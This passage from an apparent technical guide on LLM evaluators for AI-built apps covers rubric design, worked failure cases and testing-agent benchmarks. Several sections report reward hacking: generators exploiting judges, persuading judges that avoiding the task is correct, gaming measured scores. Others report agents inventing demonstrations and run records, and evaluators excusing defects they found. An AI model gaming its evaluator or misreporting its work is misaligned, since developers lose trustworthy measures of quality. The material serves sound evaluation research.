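There is some evidence that doubtful cases differ from the rest. Nukrai and colleagues' browser agent agreed with engineers far less often on runs the engineers found ambiguous, though the agent might not have recognised those runs as ambiguous.

Letting the evaluator answer "Unknown" does little to reduce either kind of leniency described earlier. An evaluator that finds a defect and calls it minor already has the information it needs. One that stops testing early doesn't know what it has missed, so it is likely to answer "pass". A program can help with the second problem by checking the log and changing a pass to "Unknown" if the evaluator never reloaded the page. The developer should track how often the evaluator answers "Unknown", because it may start giving that answer for builds it would previously have failed.

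### Work revised against its evaluator

Leniency does more damage when a generator keeps revising its work until the evaluator passes it. In the running example, suppose the generator repairs the 12 bad builds that the evaluator failed. The evaluator then passes all 100 builds, but 18 are still bad. The correction formula doesn't help, because it turns an observed failure rate of 0% into an estimate of 0%. The formula assumes the evaluator still catches 40% of bad builds, as it did with the original ones, but the evaluator catches none of the 18 that remain.

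If the evaluator had missed those 18 by chance, another round of testing would catch about seven of them. But if it missed them because it never reloads the page or always excuses an empty list, more rounds won't help. So far the generator has only repaired what the evaluator reported, without learning from it. A generator that learns from the evaluator's scores can also start exploiting the evaluator's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. The score rises, but the quality it is supposed to measure doesn't.

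*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of an LLM judge with human graders. One model revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, using feedback and scores from a second copy of itself acting as the judge. Three people graded each version with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the people did. In the last round, the people's scores fell while the judge's stayed high.

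The same model gave scores close to people's when it saw only one essay at a time. The gap between its scores and people's was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and people's scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. These results add to the case for starting each review in a fresh context. However, the judge that saw single essays never influenced the revisions, so the experiment doesn't show how closely its scores would have matched people's if it had.

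A newer paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used a judge's scores to train the generator itself instead of to guide a few revisions. Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges to match the scores of a reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, then trained generators on the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, their scores for the generator kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall.

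Liu and colleagues read the outputs of generators trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, and found that the generators had learned to avoid the task and persuade judges that this was the right response. The problem had seemed solved because the reference model also gave these generators high scores. One generator, a small Llama model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judging prompt already contained a rule against outputs that merely aimed for a high score.

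Measuring agreement before training would not have revealed the difference between the two kinds of judge. After fine-tuning, the two agreed with the reference model almost equally well on stored answers but had very different effects on the generators. The experiment used a model rather than people as its reference, and a few rounds of repairs put much less pressure on an evaluator than training does. Still, the experiment shows that good agreement on stored work doesn't guarantee the same on work that a generator has optimised for the evaluator.

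Editing a prompt can be enough to raise a judge's acceptance rate without making the agent better at its task. In one of Wahi's systems, an optimiser filled an agent's explanations with terms that the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent had become no better at identifying defects.

The problem remains if a program replaces the judge. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly rewrote code to improve a measured score. The score improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of the optimisations on Kernel-Bench, which concerns code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. A generator that knew about the butter check could write an app that always shows "200 g". The developer can make this harder by hiding some checks from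 the generator and changing the ingredients and quantities on each run.

### Qualities that no program can check

The main objection to relying on executable checks is that they cover only part of what people care about. A program can confirm that the shopping list survives a reload, but not that a tired shopper would find it easy to read. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators may be least reliable in the areas these checks miss. GPT-3.5 and the human graders both saw continued improvement in only one of the four qualities in the rubric, grammar and punctuation, which is also the easiest to check with software. For depth, detail and style, the human graders saw no further improvement after the first revision, or saw the essays get worse.

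Wahi accepts this objection and keeps a model in his system to judge what his mechanical rules can't, such as whether a new instruction will apply beyond the cases that prompted it. He also concedes that a rule catches only what its author anticipated. An evaluator that explores the app can find defects that nobody thought to check for, even if it then excuses them. A person who reads about the empty list in its log can write a reload test, after which the evaluator's opinion of how serious the defect is no longer affects the result. Readability has no such test, so the developer has to rely on the evaluator's judgement or pay a person to look.

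## Do rubrics and worked failure cases bring the evaluator closer to people?

No program can check whether a shopping list is easy to read, so the developer has to tell the evaluator what standard to apply. A rubric replaces the question "Is this good?" with narrower questions that have checkable answers. A worked failure case shows the line between pass and fail. Both can make evaluators agree more with people, but most of the gains are small, some models agree less, and almost all the evidence comes from evaluators that grade text.

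### Anthropic's criteria for web design

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic built an evaluator to grade the design of web pages before he built one to test apps. He considered "Is this design beautiful?" too hard to answer consistently, so he had Claude check each page against four criteria.

| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole with its own mood | Higher |
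| Originality | Deliberate choices; unmodified stock components or purple gradients over white cards fail | Higher |
| Craft | Sound spacing, contrast, colour harmony and type hierarchy | Lower |
| Functionality | Users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing | Lower |

He gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on craft and functionality but often produced bland pages. The weights therefore reflect Claude's weaknesses rather than what matters most to people who use the pages. A generator that often built pages nobody could navigate would need the opposite weighting.

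For apps, Rajasekaran changed the criteria to product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and set a threshold for each. Suppose an app scores 3 out of 10 for functionality and 9 for each of the others. It would pass if the average had to be at least 7, because its average is 7.5, but it would fail if every criterion had to score at least 6. These numbers are invented because he doesn't publish his own. Separate thresholds stop an app's good looks from making up for a broken feature, but the app can still pass if the evaluator gives that feature a 6.

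He also put scored examples in the design evaluator's prompt, each with a detailed breakdown. He reports that the examples aligned the evaluator's judgement with his preferences and reduced the drift in scores across revisions of a page. However, he gives no agreement figures and doesn't compare the evaluator with and without the examples.

The wording of the criteria affected the generator too, because Rajasekaran gave both agents the same text. Phrases like "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages look more alike. Even the generator's first drafts, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages from a generator without the criteria. So if a developer shares a new rubric with the generator and the scores rise, the work may have improved, the grading may have changed, or both. Higher scores also didn't guarantee pages Rajasekaran liked more. He regularly preferred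 a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose the rubric for the recipe app contains the line "The shopping list works well." Here is one way to rewrite it:

> **Shopping list** Check each condition in the running app: (1) two recipes that share an ingredient produce one line with the total quantity; (2) removing a recipe removes only the quantities it added; (3) the list is the same after the page reloads; (4) every line shows an ingredient, a quantity and a unit (salt, pepper and oil may be missing). A defect is serious if a shopper who trusts the list would buy the wrong things or have to make the list again, however rarely this would happen. Any other defect is minor. Count a fault once, even if it breaks several conditions. One serious defect or four minor ones fail the criterion.

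The numbered conditions describe things the evaluator can observe. The severity rule removes the common excuse that few users will meet the defect, and the threshold turns the findings into a verdict. The exception for salt, pepper and oil has to come from the person whose judgement the evaluator should match. The limit of four minor defects is a guess that the developer should adjust after seeing which apps people mark as failing.

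Weights are another way to express severity. For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 2,593 criteria for grading AI-written research reports and gave each a weight from −5 to 5. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, such as a false statement. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory. A report's score is the weighted sum of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

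A weighted score can hide a serious defect. If the recipe app's criteria had weights of 5 for keeping the list after a reload, 4 for merging ingredients, 3 for readability and 2 for printing, an app that lost the list but did everything else would score 9/14, or 64%. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of about 60% might mean a dangerous gap or just a lack of polish. For release decisions, the evaluator should fail any app that misses a mandatory criterion and use the weights only to compare the rest.

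In the same study, judges' agreement with nine expert annotators was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 when judges could also call a criterion "partially satisfied". The measure, macro F1, averages how well the judge matches people on each possible verdict, and 1 is perfect. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a third verdict gives the judge and the annotators another way to disagree. But a middle verdict also makes it easy for an evaluator to avoid failing a criterion when it finds a defect, so a developer who needs a pass or a fail has little reason to offer one.

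### Writing a worked failure case

Even a careful severity rule leaves room for interpretation. An evaluator might argue that a shopper wouldn't really "trust the list", for instance. A worked failure case settles one such argument in advance:

In this worked failure case, pancakes and shortbread each need 100 g of butter, and the shopping list showed 200 g. After the tester removed the pancakes, the list showed no butter, even though the shortbread still needs 100 g. The verdict is a fail because nothing on the page shows that the butter is missing, so the shopper will find out at home. An evaluator might be tempted to excuse the mistake because adding recipes works and the user can type the butter back in, but users can't repair a mistake that the app hides from them.

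The evidence should be specific enough for the evaluator to recognise a similar result in its own log. The excuse should come from a real log, since a developer may not guess how the model will rationalise a pass. The rule in the last sentence of the reason isn't specific to butter, so it would also cover an app that leaves the quantities unchanged when a user doubles the servings.

The best cases come from logs in which the evaluator found a defect and excused it. One case for each recurring kind of excuse is better than five versions of the same one, and no case should come from the held-out set. The prompt should also include outputs with minor flaws that deserve to pass. For example, a shopping list that puts butter under "baking" instead of "dairy" might make the shopper walk a little further, but the shopper can see the problem and still buys the right things. Without such examples,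 the evaluator could learn to fail any output with an oddity. Judges with rubrics can already be too strict, as *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found when it compared three of them with experts.

### Which edits to a rubric raised agreement

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of rubric edits. It used two judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, to score student essays and models' responses to instructions. The essays came from three assignments, and people had scored them overall and on separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. The responses covered 50 instructions. Three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction.

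Huynh and colleagues compared three versions of the rubric for the separate qualities and the yes-or-no questions. In the "batch" version, the judge answered everything in one call. In the "separate" version, it made one call for each criterion. The "edited" version also used separate calls, but added context and three scored examples, one each of high, medium and low quality. The table shows how adding the context and examples affected Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of the work matches people's.

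| What the judge scored | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, separate | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays: ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Argumentative essays: organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Argumentative essays: word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Argumentative essays: sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Argumentative essays: conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |
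| Essays about a source text: content | 0.610 | 0.676 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| Essays about a source text: keeping to the assignment | 0.605 | 0.666 | 0.652 | 0.668 |
| Instructions: yes-or-no questions | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on all 13 essay criteria, and every rise was statistically significant. Llama's rose on five, fell on seven and stayed the same on one. Two of Llama's rises were significant, as were its falls on organisation, word choice and sentence fluency in the argumentative essays. On the yes-or-no questions about instructions, neither judge's agreement changed significantly.

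On the argumentative essays, Llama was already closer to people than GPT-4o, and the edits brought GPT-4o roughly to where Llama had been without them. Perhaps the edits affected the two models differently because the examples supplied something that GPT-4o lacked and Llama didn't need. Huynh and colleagues added the context and examples together, so their results don't show which of the two helped GPT-4o or hurt Llama. Still, a developer can't assume that an edit that works for one model will work for another.

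Putting each criterion in its own call had a larger effect on the instructions. Tau rose from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes", possibly because an early impression of the work carried over to later criteria. Zhang and colleagues saw the same kind of leniency in a small judge. On the essays, separate calls significantly helped Llama on 11 of the 13 criteria, but they helped GPT-4o on six and hurt it on four.

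Splitting an overall judgement into parts did not reliably help. For the argumentative essays, whose overall rubric combined several complex decisions, GPT-4o matched people better on four of the five qualities than on the overall score, even in a single call. For the other two assignments, which had simpler overall rubrics, it matched people less well on most of the separate qualities. A developer with a short, clear criterion may therefore gain nothing by dividing it.

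Huynh and colleagues also cut the examples in the overall essay rubrics from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the argumentative essays and from 0.695 to 0.687 on one of the source-based assignments, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the other. Only the examples for the two assignments where agreement fell had come with explanations of their scores. This is the closest thing to evidence that the reason in a worked failure case is useful, but it is only suggestive because the rubric for the assignment where agreement rose was also the only one written for a single assignment.

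A newer model also benefited from more specific criteria. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to score four answers to each of 1,753 questions, and counted it as right if it gave the best answer the highest score. With a general prompt that mentioned qualities like helpfulness and creativity, it was right 71.7% of the time. Adding one sentence suited to the type of question raised this to 74.7%. The gain came largely from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points, and safety, where it rose by 3.3. In mathematics, the added sentence told the judge to focus on valid reasoning and accurate answers. For questions about facts and relevance, any change was too small to distinguish from chance.

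Adding detail to criteria can raise or lower agreement with people. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy, agreement under pass/fail grading rose by 1 to 3 points. When they had a model expand the criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points, in one case from 0.760 to 0.564. They suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the annotators graded against the original wording, some of the fall would be due to the judge using different criteria from theirs.

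This is a good reason to check verdicts against people's before and after a model "improves" a rubric. Checking only whether judges agree with each other isn't enough, because Han and Kim found that edits chosen without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. The rewritten shopping-list criterion is also much longer than the original, but a person decided what each added condition should require.

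### Checkable and subjective criteria

How much a rubric can achieve may depend on whether its questions have checkable answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with people on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer on task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented claims). Task quality concerned constraints that a rater could verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

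| Quality | Two people | Two judges | Judge and person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

On the two subjective qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. They seem to have shared a standard that differed from the human one. By a related measure, the average of two judges matched the human ratings of task quality at least as well as another person did. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of such judges would match people that well on the subjective qualities, because averaging removes random errors but not a shared bias.

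A judge can also become more consistent without agreeing more with people. Huynh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ranking of argumentative essays by overall score with its ranking by separate qualities. Tau between the two was 0.756 with separate calls and 0.839 with the edited rubric, but only 0.591 between the corresponding human rankings. Some of that difference arises because different people gave the two sets of human scores, but consistent verdicts still aren't evidence of a good rubric.

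The results for task quality give some support for turning vague criteria into checkable ones, but Mukherjee and colleagues had only one verifiable quality and didn't rewrite a subjective criterion to see whether agreement improved. Rewriting a criterion also changes the question, so the evaluator may agree with people on the new question but not on the original one. An evaluator and a person will nearly always agree on whether the text of a shopping list is at least 16 pixels high, but a list can meet that condition and still be hard to read. The developer therefore has to check that the apps that fail the new conditions are mostly the ones that people called unreadable.

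### How many examples, in what order and with which verdicts

No particular number of examples is clearly best. When Huynh and colleagues cut the number to three, the effects on GPT-4o were mixed. A few examples may have little effect. Van den Burg and colleagues gave judges one example for each possible label, chosen from cases on which people agreed, but the judges' agreement with people barely improved in most tasks. In one of the few exceptions, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with people about the fluency of news summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Mao and colleagues gave their mathematics judges two graded answers, but the judges' scores were still far from the expert's.

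The mix of passes and failures among the examples in a judge's prompt may matter more than the number of examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* with a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which checked answers to questions about videos against reference answers. The judge graded the same 200 answers each time, and only the four examples in its prompt changed. Two people labelled every answer, and another model settled the 30 cases on which they disagreed. Under the resulting labels, 56.5% of the answers passed. The catch rates and false alarm rates in this table are calculated from the published error counts.

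| Examples in the prompt | Answers the judge passed | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 3 failures | 58.0% | 62% | 27% |
| 2 passes, 2 failures (set A) | 55.5% | 54% | 37% |
| 2 passes, 2 failures (set B) | 55.0% | 62% | 32% |
| 3 passes, 1 failure | 86.0% | 24% | 6% |

The judge became far more lenient when most of its examples were passing ones, missing three-quarters of the bad answers, but it did not become too strict when most were failing ones. The same thing happened on a second set of 200 answers, where the judge passed 83% with mostly passing examples, although only 63.5% were labelled as passing. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so passing examples strengthen that tendency while failing ones only offset it.

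This is encouraging for worked failure cases, but far from conclusive. There was only one set of examples for each lopsided mix, and the set with mostly passes also had a different mix of question types. Nobody tested a prompt with failures alone. Even with balanced examples, the judge agreed poorly with people, with a kappa of 0.36 at best. Still, developers often give an evaluator examples of good work, and that choice made the judge worse here. Pairing each failure case with a case that narrowly passes would give a balanced set.

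Relying on a single example is risky. When Ahmad and colleagues put just one in the prompt, the judge passed between 53% and 71% of answers, depending on which of five examples they used. Part of that variation came from the generator, which was also given the example and changed the form of its answers. With four examples, the pass rate varied by about 4 percentage points once they excluded the set made up mostly of passes.

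There is less evidence about how the order of examples affects a judge. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that reordering examples could change a model's accuracy by up to 30 points, but they tested older models on text classification, not judging. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed. A developer can test the effect with little effort by running the stored cases with the examples in two or three different orders. If the verdicts change more than they do between repeated runs of the same prompt, the order matters.

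### Learning the reason or copying the verdict

An evaluator could apply the reason given in the butter example to other mistakes that an app hides from its users, or it could pick up something superficial, such as that apps involving butter fail or that most verdicts in the prompt are failures. Ahmad and colleagues found that their judge passed more answers when more of its examples were passes, which suggests that it was partly copying the verdicts in its examples. They also cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, which found that the mix of labels in a prompt influenced models more than whether those labels were correct.

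Lail and Markham found signs that a scored example mostly shows a judge how to use the scale. Adding one to GPT-5.4's prompt raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Accuracy was 72.4% whether the example came from the same type of question or an unrelated one, which suggests that the judge wasn't learning anything specific from it. A bad answer worked slightly better as the example, at 73.8%, than a good one, but the difference is within the margin of error. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer, the example no longer helped, while the one-sentence criterion still added about 2 points.

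However, their examples were very different from a worked failure case. GPT-5.4 had scored them itself, so they contained no human judgement for the judge to learn, and they gave no reasons for the scores. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, where the examples carried human scores, relevance may have made a difference. GPT-4o improved when the examples were essays from the same assignment, but not when they were written for different instructions and questions.

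When an evaluator reviews repeated revisions, its own past verdicts can act as unintended examples. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines this risk, which resembles people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see, even an uninformative one. If the previous version's score remains in the prompt, the evaluator may adjust that score instead of grading the new version afresh. Removing old scores before each review, while keeping the list of defects to retest, would avoid the problem.

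### Evidence that would settle the question for agents that test software

Results from judging text may not carry over to an agent that tests an app. An essay judge has the whole essay in its prompt, but the agent has to find the defects first. By the time it writes its verdict, a long record of clicks and screenshots may also separate that verdict from the rubric. A rubric could change both what the agent tries and how it judges what it finds, and an experiment needs to measure these effects separately.

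In a suitable experiment, people would first use and grade a set of stored apps without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The same agent would then test every app several times under four prompts: a vague instruction, a detailed rubric, a set of worked failure cases, and both together. A fifth prompt could give the failure cases without their reasons, to test whether the reasons bring the verdicts closer to people's grades. The experiment would need more than one model, since the same edits helped GPT-4o and sometimes hurt Llama.

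Besides the catch rate and false alarm rate, the researchers should report how often the evaluator passes a build after recording its defect in the log. In the running example, the evaluator excused the defect in 11 of the bad builds and failed another 12. If the logs of those 12 record the defect that made the person fail the build, the evaluator found 23 defects and excused 48% of them. A rubric that improved only the evaluator's judgement could reduce that figure to zero without helping in the 7 builds where it missed the defect.

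The test set should include three kinds of app for each failure case, to show whether the agent has learned why the example fails or only memorised it. For the butter example, the first would have the same defect, the second would hide a different mistake from the user, and the third would be a sound app that handles butter correctly. An agent that had learned the reason would fail the first two and pass the third. An agent that had only memorised the example would miss the mistake in the second and might also fail the third.

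Such an experiment needs more apps than most developers have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, a developer would need about 97 defective apps per prompt if each prompt were tested on a different set. Testing every prompt on the same apps usually requires fewer. The experiment also needs many apps without defects, to show whether a new prompt has merely made the evaluator stricter.

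## Can instructions make the evaluator test deeply?

In the running example, the evaluator missed the defects in 7 bad builds, and a stricter grading standard doesn't help with those. A rubric helps with them only if it also covers what the evaluator should try. For example, "The list is the same after the page reloads" is both a condition for passing and a reason to reload the page.

Instructions to test deeply work very well when they name the behaviour that turns out to be broken. General instructions, such as "test the app like a real user", have smaller and less reliable effects.

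### Reaching, triggering and recognising a defect

*GUITestScape* (2026), a benchmark of 61 Android apps with 508 known defects, divides testing into three steps: reaching the part of the app that contains the defect, triggering the defect, and detecting it. In the recipe app, the evaluator has to open the shopping list, reload the page while the list has something on it, and realise that the reload should not have emptied the list.

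*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 open-source web apps, each in a version with a real bug that its developers later fixed. An agent received the code, a running copy of the app, a browser and a one-sentence instruction, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." The best of the 15 agents ran on Grok 4.6 and repaired the target bug without breaking nearby features in 59.0% of the apps. Nine agents did so in fewer than half. When five of the agents received a description of the bug instead, each repaired about 96% of the bugs, so the hard part was finding them.

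A model then read the agents' logs to find where they had stopped. On average, agents reached the faulty feature in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. In about a quarter of runs, they reached the feature but either didn't trigger the bug or didn't recognise it.

The bug in Focalboard, a project management tool, takes nine steps and two accounts to see. When one user shares a board with another, the board never appears in the second user's sidebar. Yao and colleagues found from the logs of four agents that all four had reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs without comment. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the behaviour was intended, because the app's existing tests expected no change to the sidebar. More exploration would not have helped the last two agents, since they had already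 seen the failure.

### Why testing stays shallow

An evaluator may lack a good list of things to try. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people write 1,750 test items for 100 AI-built web apps. The apps failed 448 of these items. Each agent wrote its own checklist from the request for an app, then carried it out in a browser. The agents' checklists covered 60% to 66% of the human items. They included 76% to 83% of the main functions but only 40% to 54% of the rules an app should enforce, such as refusing to book one meeting room twice for the same time.

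Kong and colleagues also gave four models the human checklist.

| Model | Defects caught, own checklist | Defects caught, human checklist | Reported defects that were real, own checklist | Reported defects that were real, human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 63.4% | 25.8% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% | 47.4% | 32.1% | 61.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 38.7% | 34.6% | 53.4% |
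| MiMo-V2-Flash | 24.6% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 44.3% |

The human checklist improved both measures for every model, whereas stricter grading would usually catch more defects but also produce more false reports. The gain was largest for rules the models had tended to leave out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 20.3% of broken rules with its own checklist and 72.6% with the human one. However, GPT-5.1 missed more than a third of the defects even when its checklist included them all.

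The prompt probably made the agents' checklists less complete. It allowed at most 20 items and told the agent to prioritise core requirements. A sample of 60 checklists from three models averaged 19 items, so the models would probably have written more without the limit. The agent also wrote its checklist without opening the app.

Another cause is that agents read code instead of running the app. The standard prompt in *SWEeper-Bench* tells agents to test in the browser like a real user. When Yao and colleagues removed this instruction but left the browser installed, GPT-5.6 Luna opened it for 2 of the 200 apps and GLM 5.3 for 6. With the instruction, both used the browser for every app. GLM repaired 31.5% of the bugs without the instruction and 43.5% with it. Luna repaired 39.5% without it and 42.0% with it, a difference of five apps that could be chance. The deleted text also told agents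 to keep exploring after the first bug, so some of GLM's gain may have come from persistence rather than the browser.

Using the browser more doesn't guarantee better testing. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 517 browser actions per app and repaired 28.0% of the bugs, while Claude Fable 5.1 used the browser in only a quarter of its turns and repaired 56.5%.

Agents also stop once the main features seem to work. In *SWEeper-Bench*, they had up to eight hours for each app, but Grok 4.6 took 12 minutes on average. In AbanteCart, a program for running online shops, it fixed phone numbers, addresses and notifications on the profile page, then stopped after 7.8 minutes without trying the photo upload, which contained the bug. Grok still had the best overall result, so a short run doesn't necessarily mean the agent was careless.

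*GUITester* (2026) offers the explanation that these agents normally work to complete tasks. An agent trying to save a recipe may treat a dead "Save" button as an obstacle and press Enter instead, or assume that it clicked in the wrong place. Kong and colleagues found that agents similarly passed items when they had seen no explicit evidence either way, but also made the opposite mistake of reporting a defect when a page was merely slow to update. Telling an agent to distrust the app would correct only the tendency to overlook defects.

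Limits on time matter most when the budget is small. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, gave agents 30 small games containing 124 known bugs and varied the number of actions they could take. Some runs also came with the game's design documents and source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, found these shares of the bugs:

| Information available | 50 actions | 100 actions | 200 actions | 500 actions |
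|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game only | 16.9% | 23.4% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| The game, design documents and source code | 25.0% | 34.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

Giving the agent ten times as many actions roughly doubled the number of bugs it found. However, it found more bugs in 200 actions with the documents and code than in 500 without them, so knowing what the game was supposed to do helped more than extra playing time. Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent without a memory of earlier play kept retesting the same things. An evaluator given more actions will waste some of them unless it keeps a record of what it has tried.

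In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao and colleagues told three agents to keep working for 20, 40, 60 or 80 minutes on the same 40 apps. Results improved from 20 to 40 minutes but not after that, although the sample was too small for the differences to be statistically significant.

Missing tools set a harder limit: with only one account, an evaluator can't see Focalboard's empty sidebar at all.

### How many bugs agents find, and how many they imagine

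| Benchmark | Software tested | Best result on known bugs | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWEeper-Bench* | 200 open-source web apps | 59.0% found and repaired (Grok 4.6) | Not measured |
| *WebTestBench* | 100 AI-built web apps | 33.3% found (GPT-5.1) | 74% of the defects GPT-5.1 reported |
| *GBQA* | 30 games | 48.4% found (Claude Opus 4.6) | Not scored |

These rates aren't directly comparable. *SWEeper-Bench* asked agents to "find and fix issues", so they knew something was wrong, which an evaluator normally doesn't. It also scored only one bug per app, so agents got no credit for fixing others. It is the only one of the three benchmarks to include models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the other two probably understate what current agents can find.

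There is less evidence on false reports. Jiang and colleagues didn't score them, but while building *GBQA*, professional testers rejected 254 (67%) of 378 candidate bug reports, most or all of which came from a testing agent. Jiang and colleagues argue that missed bugs do more harm than false reports, because a human reviewer can filter the reports. That is reasonable when a person reads them, but when an evaluator sends its findings straight to a generator, nobody filters them, and the generator may try to fix a feature that already worked.

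### Agreeing on the tests before the build

In Anthropic's app-building harness, the generator and evaluator dealt with the missing list by agreeing on tests before each stage, or sprint. Rajasekaran calls this agreement a sprint contract. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the two exchanged files until the evaluator accepted the proposal. The evaluator then filed a bug for anything in the running app that did not meet the agreed criteria.

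The third sprint, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. With criteria this detailed, the evaluator doesn't have to decide what "a working level editor" means when it is about to give a verdict. Agreeing on the criteria in advance also stops them from drifting towards whatever the generator built. That drift occurred when Rosset and colleagues' verifier wrote its rubric and scored the run in one step.

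A contract's weakness is that the generator drafts it. A generator that overlooks interrupted uploads is unlikely to propose a test for them, and an evaluator running on the same model may overlook them too. The generator also has the full contract and can tailor its work to it. A developer can address both problems by having a person write a separate set of required exploration paths and showing it only to the evaluator.

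### Required exploration paths

The most useful things to require before a verdict lie off the main route: unusual inputs, errors, data that should still be there later, and features several screens deep. This one covers photo uploads in the recipe app:

> **Required path: recipe photos.** Do all of this in the running app before giving a verdict. The test files are in the folder `samples`.
>
> 1. Add a photo to a recipe. Check that the recipe shows that photo.
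> 2. Reload the page, then log out and back in. The photo should still be there.
> 3. Add a different photo with the same file name to a second recipe. Each recipe should keep its own photo.
> 4. Try an empty file, a text file renamed to end in ".jpg", and a photo just over the size limit. Each time, the app should explain the problem and keep the existing photo.
> 5. Start uploading the largest permitted photo and leave the page before it finishes. The recipe should still open.
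> 6. Delete the first recipe's photo. It should disappear from the recipe, the recipe list and the print view, and the second recipe should keep its photo.
> 7. Use at least 15 more actions to look for upload problems that these steps don't cover.
>
> For each step, record what you did, what you expected, what you saw, and "pass" or "fail". If you can't carry out a step, write "not tested" and say why.

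The steps include the expected results because an agent can reach a failure without recognising it, as happened in the Focalboard runs. They describe situations instead of individual clicks, so they still work if the generator moves a button. The developer supplies the files because an evaluator without an oversized photo, for example, might skip the test that needs one.

The best evidence for required paths comes from the agent that graded repairs in *SWEeper-Bench*. It ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and could see the app but not the code. For each app, it followed written steps that specified what to click, what to type and what counted as a failure. When Yao and colleagues tested the agent, it failed 99.8% of the faulty versions and passed 99.8% of the repaired ones. When the same model had to look for the bugs itself, it found and repaired only 42.0%.

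This comparison shows the most a path could achieve, because the people who wrote the steps already knew about the bug. Someone writing a path for a new app has to guess where the bugs will be. The human checklist in *WebTestBench* is closer to that situation because its writers started from the request, although they then adjusted the items to fit the finished app. GPT-5.1 caught 63.4% of defects with that checklist.

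### Making every pass cite what the evaluator saw

The last paragraph of the upload path discourages the evaluator from passing anything that hasn't visibly failed. An evaluator that never reloaded the page has no observation to record for step 2, so the accurate entry is "not tested". The harness can then treat the test as incomplete and send the evaluator back to finish it.

The evaluator might also invent an observation. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes this problem in agents that check bug reports by writing a small program to demonstrate each bug. The agents were biased towards success, and some produced demonstrations that didn't work or records of runs that never happened. *AnyPoC*'s own system, built to resist this, rejected 9.7 times as many false bug reports as leading coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An evaluator could just as easily invent evidence for a pass.

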